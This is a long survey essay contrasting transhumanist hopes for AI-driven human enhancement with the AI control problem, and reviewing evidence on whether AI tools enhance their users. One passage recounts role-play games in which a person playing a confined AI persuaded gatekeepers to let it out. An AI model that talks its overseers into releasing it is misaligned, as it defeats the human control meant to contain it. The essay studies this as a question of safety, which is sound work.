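# Advanced AI as Human Enhancement or as a Control Problem, and the Critiques of Technological Utopianism

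## What transhumanism and AI safety mean by enhancement, superintelligence and control

People who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly described it either as a way to raise human beings above their present limits or as a powerful agent in its own right, which humans may fail to control. The first view looks to longer lives, stronger minds, or minds joined to machines. For a long time many writers held both views, sometimes in a single text, though the two now look like the positions of opposed camps.

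Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA in March 1993. He expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to set off "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" (Vinge, 1993). If people could shape that event to their liking, he wrote, "humans themselves would become their own successors" and live about as long as the universe allows. Much of the later dispute is about whether people could achieve that outcome if he was right about the loss of control.

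### The terms

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires. A drug that restores a dementia patient's memory is a treatment, but it would be an enhancement if it gave a healthy person a better memory than anyone has now. In an April 1998 email, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that in conversation he summed up transhumanism as the view that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits and change the human condition (Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Declaration*). This view combines a forecast about what people can do with an ethical claim about what they should do, and a critic may accept either one without the other.

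In *What Is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that transhumanists reject the assumption that human nature stays constant while tools, wealth and culture change around it. Among the prospects he listed was superintelligence, by which he meant an AI that outclasses the best human brains in nearly every field, including practical wisdom and social skills. By this definition, a program that outperforms every living person only at chess or proving theorems is not a superintelligence.

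The enhancement view describes advanced AI as a way to extend human powers or lives. The control view describes it as a separate agent whose goals and actions humans must be able to direct or limit. A smaller group of writers holds a successor view, in which advanced AI is a legitimate heir to humanity and its takeover need not be a disaster.

On the control view, the makers of a superintelligence face the control problem, which is how to ensure that it does what they intend. One proposed answer is alignment, which means giving an AI system goals or values that match those of some person or group. This definition leaves open whose values count. Alignment is also different from control, because a system with goals its makers do not share is under control for as long as it is confined, and an aligned system might still be impossible for anyone to stop.

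Merging means joining human minds to AI systems, either by brain implant or by copying a mind into a computer. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how copying would work. Someone scans a particular brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into automated microscopes. They reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, combine it with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive this.

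Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures in which nobody dies. If humanity's potential lies in what it might become, then staying as it is forever could also count as a catastrophe. The definition therefore leans towards the enhancement view, even though writers on AI safety mostly use it to talk about extinction.

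How to weigh such a risk depends on whose good counts. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the good of people who would exist only if we act in certain ways. Critics often accuse the whole enterprise of technological utopianism, the belief that technology can bring about an ideal or nearly ideal condition of life. Many of these critics defend finitude, the condition of being limited, vulnerable and mortal.

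The terms "posthuman" and "posthumanism" cause the most confusion. In transhumanist writing, a posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, and many transhumanists hope to become one. Posthumanism is a family of academic theories that reject the special standing of the human. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) traces these theories to two complaints about humanism: that its supposedly universal human being left out women, the enslaved and the colonised, and that setting humans apart from nature encouraged them to wreck it. Posthumanists see the human being as the product of many forces and relations, without control over any of them, and this view gives no reason to want cognitive enhancement.

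Transhumanism and posthumanism are easy to confuse because both deny that human nature is fixed or sacred, and Farman places transhumanists within a wider "posthuman turn". But he notes that other scholars call transhumanism humanism on steroids. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, reports that Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska go further and put the two at opposite poles of a future politics, with transhumanists pointing "up" towards technological boldness and posthumanists "down" towards precaution and the environment. An objection to one can therefore fail to apply to the other. For example, when the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warn that "posthumans" might enslave or slaughter ordinary people, they mean genetically altered humans, so their warning does not apply to posthumanist theory.

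### From Bernal to Vinge

The wish to surpass the human condition by technology is older than the electronic computer. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, which speculated about space colonies, bionic implants and brains that live on without bodies. The biologist Julian Huxley supplied the word "transhumanism". He was also a eugenicist, which later critics hold against the whole tradition. Bostrom dates the word to 1927 and Farman to 1957. The later date looks right, because both quote the same sentence, that the human species can transcend itself if it wishes, but Farman takes it from Huxley's 1957 essay, while Bostrom took it secondhand from a 2004 book. Huxley's essay is an odd founding text for a technological movement, since it called for "techniques of spiritual development" and left out the space travel and reproductive technology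 he had speculated about elsewhere.

In the early 1960s, two computer researchers proposed a more modest form of enhancement that required no change to the brain. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) for a close partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while machines did the routine work that fills most of a researcher's day. He conceded that machines alone might eventually out-think the partnership, but did not claim to know when. Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a trained person and that person's language, tools and methods as a single system. He argued that improving any part would let the whole system handle harder problems.

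The mathematician Norbert Wiener stated the opposite worry in a 1960 article for *Science*. If people give a purpose to a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to intervene before it finishes, they had better be sure that the purpose is the one they really want. This applies even if the machine is no more intelligent than its makers, because people often ask for slightly the wrong thing, and a fast machine can act on the request before they can correct it.

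In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good extended the worry to machines more intelligent than people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes that condition, but Bostrom, in his history, ends the quotation just before it, which makes the passage read as a promise. Good's premises are also weaker than his conclusion, because they establish that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, how quickly,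 or whether each round would be harder than the last.

Vinge adopted the idea of an intelligence explosion and named four ways it might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought most people had only the first in mind when they spoke of superhuman intelligence. He grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification (IA) and treated it as a second path, alongside AI, to the same event. The explosion depends on greater-than-human intelligence that can produce more of itself, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether that intelligence began as a program or a person.

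Vinge expected IA to be the easier route. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on human intelligence ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then creating one in a machine. He also thought that IA was already well under way unnoticed, since every improvement in people's ability to get or share information was in some sense a gain in intelligence. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. His proposals ranged from human-computer teams at chess tournaments to direct brain-computer links. He wrote that a link of even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second if the electrodes could be placed precisely enough.

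This standard is so broad that a telephone counts as intelligence amplification, yet a well-equipped researcher is far from a being that surpasses us in intelligence as much as we surpass other animals. Vinge gave reasons to think that people would keep improving their tools, but much less reason to think that the improvements would add up to a superhuman mind in which a person was still recognisable.

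Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would offer clearly safer approaches, since it would let humans take part in the change, but he admitted that he ended up sure only that the proposals deserved consideration. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out to be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". His distinction between AI and IA is therefore between two technologies, and doesn't imply that IA is safe.

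He did not expect anyone to prevent the event either, arguing that every advance in automation brings such a military and economic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else makes the advance first. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### One community with both views

The Extropians, who took Vinge most seriously, were already organised. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More's principles for the movement were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, with no obvious warning in any of them. Bostrom thinks the institute's mailing list mattered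 more than its conferences. Anders Sandberg, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson were among the list's regulars in the mid-1990s.

Transhumanists argued about prediction and risk as well as about living longer. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's singularity by email. The participants included Vinge and a young Eliezer Yudkowsky. Finney began with an analogy he called attractive, that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. If so, people can no more predict what posthumans will do than insects can understand a city. The analogy is awkward for enthusiasts because it applies equally to beings they hope to become and beings they may have to restrain.

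In the same year, 22 people, including More, Sandberg and Bostrom, wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), a short statement of shared principles. An early version, which Bostrom reprinted in 2005, says it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibition kept the benefits of technology from arriving, or if intelligent life died out through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. By 2009, the declaration also called reducing existential risks an urgent priority that deserved heavy funding, alongside preserving life and health. Neither version mentions a machine that acts against its makers. The danger in both is mostly what people might do with their tools, and artificial minds appear in the 2009 text only as beings whose well-being matters.

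The step from there to the control view is easiest to follow in one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. On 27 July, Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. MIRI now describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". It says that between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and that most of its research turned to that.

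Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality at all. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and do it, so people should build one as soon as possible and nobody would need to control it. Without that assumption, the same forecast of an intelligence explosion that had been a reason to hurry became a reason for fear. In his book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which dates from this shift, he considered whether creating a transhuman mind would benefit the world and what design would make it benevolent.

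Yudkowsky did not yet want anyone to stop developing AI. The institute's tax filings up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, so it was still trying to build the kind of machine it had begun to worry about. It also kept its ties to transhumanism, sponsoring the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether people could keep such a machine confined, which Vinge had thought hopeless. He played a confined AI in two role-playing games, each with a different volunteer as the gatekeeper, and persuaded both to let it out. Two games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the certainty that a gatekeeper could simply keep refusing.

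Thomas writes that any inquiry that found the dangers greater than the benefits would seem to contravene transhumanist ideology. MIRI's history is evidence against this. The organisation grew out of transhumanist circles, yet it now expects human extinction by default and calls for a halt to AI development until the alignment problem is solved. Thomas could fairly reply that a temporary halt only postpones enhancement and doesn't abandon the hope of it, but he would then be conceding that a transhumanist can judge a particular technology too dangerous to build now. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, went on to write *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known statement of the control view.

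By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for limits on AI development. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced that his company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and he asked that the US government be able to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*, 2026). Earlier that month ABC News had reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman added that the limits could rise with confidence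 in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

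## The argument that advanced AI can enhance human beings, and the moral objections

Defenders of the enhancement view seldom set it out as a formal argument, but most of what they write about AI fits three premises and a conclusion:

1. Greater capacities, such as a better memory or a longer healthy life, are good for the person who has them.
2. The line between therapy and enhancement carries no moral weight, so any reason to restore a lost capacity is also a reason to raise a healthy one.
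3. Advanced AI can raise human capacities.
4. Therefore people have a reason to build advanced AI.

The conclusion is modest because other reasons might outweigh this one. Someone could accept the whole argument and still oppose building a superintelligence on the grounds that nobody would be able to control it. The best-known moral objections concern the first two premises. Philosophers raised most of them against genetic engineering in the early 2000s, and some apply to AI better than others.

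### What counts as an enhancement

In "Well-Being and Enhancement" (2011), Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane defended a welfarist definition of enhancement as any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life in that person's circumstances. By this standard, a cure for dementia is an enhancement, but a sharper memory might not be one for someone who would mostly relive a war. In *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Blackford uses the plainer definition of raising capacities that are not impaired.

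The argument depends on how enhancement is defined. The welfarist definition makes every enhancement good for its bearer, so premise 1 needs no defence. But premise 3 then means that AI will make people's lives go better, which is far harder to establish than the claim that it will help them write software faster. The plainer definition makes premise 3 easier to establish, but premise 1 then needs a defence. An argument that uses the welfarist definition for premise 1 and the plainer one for premise 3 equivocates.

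Premise 1 has a difficulty with goods that depend on rank. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) quotes the bioethicist Søren Holm, who asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. If everyone becomes cleverer, nobody gets ahead, and the same holds for anything people want only in order to beat others. But intelligence also lets people find cures and enjoy difficult books, and those benefits don't shrink when others have them too.

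The usual case for premise 2 is that nobody can say where therapy ends and enhancement begins. Blackford mentions vaccination and the contraceptive pill, which may be neither. Ageing is even harder to classify, because some biologists now call it a disease, which would make slowing it a therapy, yet most people in the debate treat life extension as a standard example of enhancement. The line is therefore blurred, but people can still treat a blurred line as morally important, as they do with the line between childhood and adulthood.

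A better argument starts from the reason therapy is good. A dementia patient wants her memory back so that she can recognise her children and follow a conversation, and the value of doing those things doesn't depend on having once been able to do them. Treating her can still be more urgent than enhancement, so a health service with little money can reasonably treat her before it enhances anyone else. Premise 2 is therefore too strong, but the argument requires only the weaker claim that enhancement is good for the same kind of reason as therapy.

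The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts that much but, as Blackford reports, he endorses only moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is now humanly possible. He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it, because he thinks that if we fully understood what it involves, we would prefer to stay roughly as we are. This objection is a more serious obstacle for transhumanists than the line between therapy and enhancement, because most of the enhancement they hope to get from superintelligence is radical.

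In "Transhumanist Values" (2004), Bostrom borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis the idea that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this view, people can have values they have never had the chance to discover. If appreciating some goods requires capacities that no human has, our own values may already give us a reason to become posthuman. Bostrom and Ord illustrate the point with a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, so it could not have weighed them in its decision.

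The same ignorance applies to new kinds of misery. The story of the tribe is persuasive partly because we know how it turned out and judge the result by values that came with the larger brain. Blackford thinks this is a general problem with radical enhancement, because such enhancement would change the standards by which people later judge it. He concludes that even sympathisers have some reason to proceed in small steps. Bostrom's argument shows that our present tastes are a poor guide to what is worth having, but not what proportion of the unexplored possibilities are good.

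### Three routes from AI to a more capable person

Premise 3 covers three different routes to enhancement. In the first, a person uses AI as a tool to do what they could not do alone. Engelbart treated a person and their tools as a single system, so he would have counted any such gain as enhancement. The welfarist definition is stricter because it requires a change in the person, which can be checked by taking the tool away. Someone who learned Spanish from an AI tutor can still speak it, while someone who relied on an AI interpreter cannot. Experiments would have to show which outcome is more common with real tools.

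On the second route, AI invents medicines and enhancements. If an AI system discovered a drug that slows ageing, the drug would work in the body just as it would if a human chemist had found it, and the patient would not need to use a computer. The AI's contribution would be to make the discovery sooner. Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" relies heavily on this route. Much of its appeal comes from cures, so someone who disapproves of all enhancement could still support it.

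AI might also merge with the person. The machine's abilities would then belong to the person as eyesight does now, rather than to a separate agent they ask for help. This is the fullest form of enhancement, but also the one in which the same person is least certain to survive. Bostrom and Ord concede that a sufficiently radical change might replace someone with a different person, though they point out that children's minds change profoundly and nobody thinks it bad for them to grow up. The comparison works well for gradual changes but is less reassuring about sudden ones, because a child has years in which to carry memories and attachments forward.

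The three routes also give reasons to build different machines. An ordinary chatbot can serve the first, and a narrow program that designs proteins could serve the second. Neither route is a reason to build an autonomous system that surpasses people at nearly everything, unless narrower systems would fail or take much longer. They might if ageing turns out to need a kind of research ability that no narrow system has, but that is a claim about biology and research that premise 3 doesn't include.

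### Enhancement or service at Meta and OpenAI

The heads of two AI companies now describe their products in terms of human enhancement. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a superintelligence that "helps you achieve your goals" and helps you "grow to become the person you aspire to be". He said that rivals, whom he did not name, wanted instead to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a dole.

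Most of what Zuckerberg describes is a service. A system that achieves your goals for you is like a good household staff, and employing staff does not make wealthy people more capable. Growing into the person you aspire to be is different because it requires you to change. Being "a better friend", another of his examples, also requires you to change, though an agent that remembered birthdays and wrote the messages could make its user look like a better friend without changing them.

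Both kinds of promise, service and enhancement, appear in more detail in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026. He described a service in the form of an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" on health, finances and home management. He also described a tutor with unlimited patience and a doctorate in every subject, which would be enhancement if its pupils learned. He wrote that his eight-year-old daughter can now spend an evening producing videos that would once have taken him months or been impossible. This is evidence of greater output, but it gives little indication of what she could do without the system.

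Zuckerberg argued that employment depends on whether individuals' capabilities grow as fast as automation, and cited "recent statistics" suggesting that they might. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that he gave no source for the statistics. It adds that Meta's automated advertising suite, with an annual revenue run rate above $75 billion, does work that media buyers used to do.

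Sam Altman made a version of this argument in a post on X, which LatestLY's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Elevate Not Replace Humans* covered on 3 May 2026. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people and not to build "entities to replace them". Augmenting people sounds like enhancement, but in the same post he imagined that people who did not want to work hard would not have to, and could still have an "amazing life of prosperity". Those people might be no more capable than anyone is today.

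A month later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote of "increasing [people's] capabilities" and of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). They called automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous, and expected that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing". That role is a form of authority, which a person can hold, as a monarch can, without being especially able. It would develop people's judgement only if the decisions were hard and people saw the results of getting them wrong. Both companies can promise a service with some confidence, and that service may enhance users who choose to learn from it.

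### Sandel on life as a gift

In *Transhumanism and Society*, Lilley (2013) calls the opponents of enhancement "conservationists" and notes that they come from both the religious right and the secular left. The three whom philosophers discuss most don't agree on what enhancement would damage.

In "The Case against Perfection" (2004), Michael Sandel objects mainly to the wish for mastery. Nobody fully earns their talents, and Sandel thinks seeing them as gifts keeps successful people humble and willing to share with the less lucky. Parents learn a similar acceptance from children they did not choose, which he calls "openness to the unbidden". A parent who designs a child trades some of that acceptance for control. He also criticizes parents who drill a child into a tennis champion by ordinary means, so he objects to the attitude more than the technique.

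Sandel allows medicine because he thinks healing lets a person's natural capacities flourish, so his argument depends on the line between medicine and enhancement that premise 2 denies. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), Bostrom answered that some of nature's gifts are poisoned, and that people are wise to refuse cancer, malaria, dementia and ageing, among others. Once we refuse some gifts, we have to judge each one by what it does to us. Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford quotes with approval, similarly argues that people can see both good and bad in human nature, so they must be judging it by a standard somewhat independent of it.

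This refutes the idea that a trait deserves respect because it is natural. It is a weaker objection to Sandel's point about attitudes, because a parent can welcome a malaria vaccine and still think parents are wrong to want to choose a child's every trait.

When adults use AI on themselves, the objection about parents and children mostly no longer applies. The worry about mastery remains, because becoming "the person you aspire to be" is a project of self-design, though learning the piano is one too. Sandel's point about sharing could even favour AI tools. He fears that enhanced people will regard their talents as their own achievement and feel they owe nothing to others. Someone who pays a company every month for an ability can hardly see it that way. A drug or an implant becomes a lasting part of the user, so it would be easier to forget that the ability came from others.

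### Habermas on being designed by others

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with the relation between the designer and the designed. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that a child can later challenge and reject what her parents taught her, but she cannot revise their one-sided decision about the genetic traits they chose for her. He feared that she would then find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her.

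Habermas exempts the prevention of grave disease from his objection because parents may presume that the future child would consent. This reason for distinguishing therapy from enhancement doesn't depend on any theory about nature's gifts, and it is a better defence of the distinction than Sandel's.

Bostrom replied that such a person would be mistaken to think she had less choice in life. She would not have chosen her genes if they had been left to chance either, and if her parents selected for health, intelligence and self-control, she would probably have more options. He seems right about her options, but Habermas was also concerned that her genes would reflect a plan made by parents she has to live with, which is not true of genes left to chance. The harm would presumably depend on how specific the plan was. A child whose parents selected for a strong immune system would have little to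 resent compared with one whose parents selected her to be a concert pianist.

An adult who takes up an AI tool consents to it and can stop, so the complaint about an irrevocable decision fails. But the complaint about a one-sided relation gets stronger, because parents select a genome only once, while a company can alter an agent every week, and its users cannot easily find out what the company has trained it to encourage. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman's own warning about the extreme case, that results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else".

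Zuckerberg's solution is for each agent to share its user's goals and not Meta's. But PPC Land noticed that his letter never mentions advertising, which earned Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The omission leaves open how a company with that income would keep its own interests out of an agent that knows its users' hopes in detail, though it doesn't prove that the agents will work for advertisers. Children who grow up with such an agent are closer to Habermas's original case because somebody else chose it for them, although they can argue with the agent and eventually stop using it, which they can't do with a genome.

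### Fukuyama on equal dignity

Francis Fukuyama's objection to enhancement is political. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that equal rights rest on something all humans share, which he called Factor X. It is what remains of a person after we set aside accidental traits such as sex, skin colour and talent. He identified it with the whole that reason, language and the human emotions form together, rather than with reason or language alone. If biotechnology changed that whole in some people, he thought, there would no longer be a basis for treating everyone as equals, and the enhanced might claim greater rights.

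Bostrom replied that dignity has two meanings. One is moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, which doesn't come in degrees. The other is a kind of excellence or nobility that people have to different extents. Enhancement could increase the second without affecting the first. He added that Western societies had already extended full moral status to women, to people without property and to people who were not white, and could extend it to posthumans without taking it from anyone.

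That deals well with whether humans could respect posthumans, but Fukuyama mostly fears that posthumans would not respect humans. The earlier extensions corrected a mistake, because the people left out already had the capacities of those who excluded them. Posthumans would really be superior, and they would decide whether to go on treating the rest as equals. Bostrom can fairly say that modern states already protect people of very unequal ability, and that no democracy weights votes by intelligence. But present differences in ability are small compared with the ones transhumanists hope for.

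AI tools don't change the human species, so they leave Factor X intact, but they could still make power very unequal. Zuckerberg's answer is to distribute them widely. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer than they are now. This is also a decent answer to Holm, since everybody would get better courts without anyone gaining an advantage. PPC Land objects that he overlooks the intermediate case, in which everyone has access but some have much more of it. This case is likely because Zuckerberg proposes free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power.

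Bostrom and Ord would ask such critics whether the world would be better if nobody had expensive AIDS treatments until everybody could have them, or if nobody had learned to read while only elites could. Most people would say no. But a large enough lead in AI might let those who have it keep everyone else from catching up, which literacy did not do. Merging with AI raises Fukuyama's problem in full. If a superintelligence stays separate from us, the superior party isn't human, and whether it would respect anyone becomes part of the control problem.

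### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. This suggests that the bias is common, but it does not show that any given critic of enhancement has it.

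The reversal test is their way of finding out. It applies to anything that can vary by degrees, and goes as follows:

1. Someone believes that raising a capacity would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them whether lowering it would be good.
3. If they say no, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small step in either direction makes things worse.
4. Ask them why. Very few of the possible levels are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. If they have no good reason, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

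Bostrom and Ord briefly apply the test to lifespan. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics raised several worries about much longer lives and even wondered whether longevity had already gone too far. It then said it would not favour reducing the average lifespan. It also denied that the present average was ideal, so it may have been listing problems without judging the overall result.

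Suppose people have 80 healthy years. A firmer critic would have to judge that things would go worse overall if people had 90. When asked about 70, the critic says that would be worse too. American life expectancy rose by thirty years during the twentieth century. If the critic approves of that rise, the best length for a life has to be close to the length that the increase happens to have reached.

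Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to justify the claim that a human trait is already at its best level, using intelligence as their example. Applied to lifespan, the first is that evolution would already have produced the best length. But evolution favours reproduction rather than a good life, and it shaped us for conditions that no longer exist. The second is transition costs, since pensions and careers would need redesigning. That redesign would happen once, while the extra years would keep benefiting people, although an ageing elite that never retired would do lasting harm. The third is risk, which counts against the change only if the expected harms exceed the expected benefits. The fourth is the person-affecting view, but here it favours the change, because people already alive would get the extra years.

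Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is for critics who still appeal to such costs. Suppose pollution is about to shorten healthy lives, and doctors offset it with a permanent treatment that slows ageing. Nearly everyone would approve. Years later the pollution clears, and people will live longer than they did before it unless they do something to prevent that. Hardly anyone would recommend heavy smoking to bring lifespans back to the old level. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the longer life is acceptable then, there is a strong case for using the treatment where there was never any pollution.

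Their argument is strong against someone who predicts bad consequences from a modest extension of life, but other opponents can resist it. Sandel seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would answer yes at step 2, and Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass. They also say the test cannot fully address objections about rights, including the central part of Habermas's. The double version has another weakness because it relies on our reluctance to undo a benefit, and some of that reluctance may be omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing.

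The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who shares this view can oppose change in either direction without claiming that the present is a local optimum. It would be an odd reason to oppose longer lifespans, since the existing valuable things are people and a longer life preserves them, but it is a stronger objection to merging with AI.

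Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. A critic who rejects both 70 and 90 healthy years has to explain why, but one who rejects both 40 and 800 may not. The test therefore supports moderate enhancement much better than radical enhancement, and does little to challenge Agar's position.

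One could also apply the test to AI itself by asking people who oppose more capable systems whether they would prefer less capable ones. Some would say yes and so pass the test. Those who want to stop at roughly the present level can use the argument from risk, because they think the next step might kill everyone while waiting would do comparatively little harm. Bostrom and Ord could set that argument aside for human intelligence partly because they had assumed a safe and affordable treatment, and nobody can assume that a superintelligence would be safe and affordable.

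## Whether AI tools and brain implants enhance the people who use them

One test of whether an AI system has enhanced its user is to take the system away and see what the user can still do. Another is to see whether the two together do better than either could alone, a result researchers call synergy. If they do, the person must be adding something the system lacks.

Synergy is automatic with older tools. A telescope cannot discover a comet by itself, so any comet an astronomer finds with one is a joint achievement. An AI system can often do the whole task without its user, so synergy is no longer guaranteed. Both tests are too strict by Engelbart's broader standard, because a person can do much better with a tool than without it and still fail them.

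### Results with the tool in use

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images. It measured differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding AI improved results when the person was the stronger partner, but adding a person to a stronger AI made results worse.

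Generative AI has not changed this so far, even though people can question a chatbot about its answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, this time by 0.53, so a typical person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. They again fell short of the better partner alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

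The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI working alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers also excluded studies that had not been peer reviewed, so most of the models tested are probably well behind those of late 2026. But newer models are more likely to outperform their users, and in the 2024 analysis, a human partner worsened performance in that situation.

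A person can make a good AI system's results worse by overruling it when it is right. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right and its user overrules it in 20. If the system was right in 15 of those and the user corrects the other 5, the two together get 80 right. To improve on the system, the user has to overrule it mostly when it is wrong, which is difficult for someone with less knowledge of the cases than the system has.

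In the 2026 data, AI raised people's results most where the AI alone was stronger than the person. A better model can therefore raise its user's score while leaving the user less to contribute. At the extreme, the user just passes on the machine's answer and has received a service rather than an enhancement. Both synergy and the gain over people alone were greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is close to the partnership Licklider proposed in 1960. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

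### What users keep when the tool is gone

Schools have good reason to care about lasting gains, because pupils eventually have to work without the tutor. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints and withhold answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%.

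Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had used only books and notes. The hints had prevented the harm, but almost none of the large improvement during practice carried over to the exam.

A smaller study got a more encouraging result. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems from four subject areas. Those who received help from ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. The Turkish trial compared ChatGPT with books and notes rather than with no help, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher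 education*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4. Both models are old now, but the result fits the Turkish one, where two versions of the same model had very different effects.

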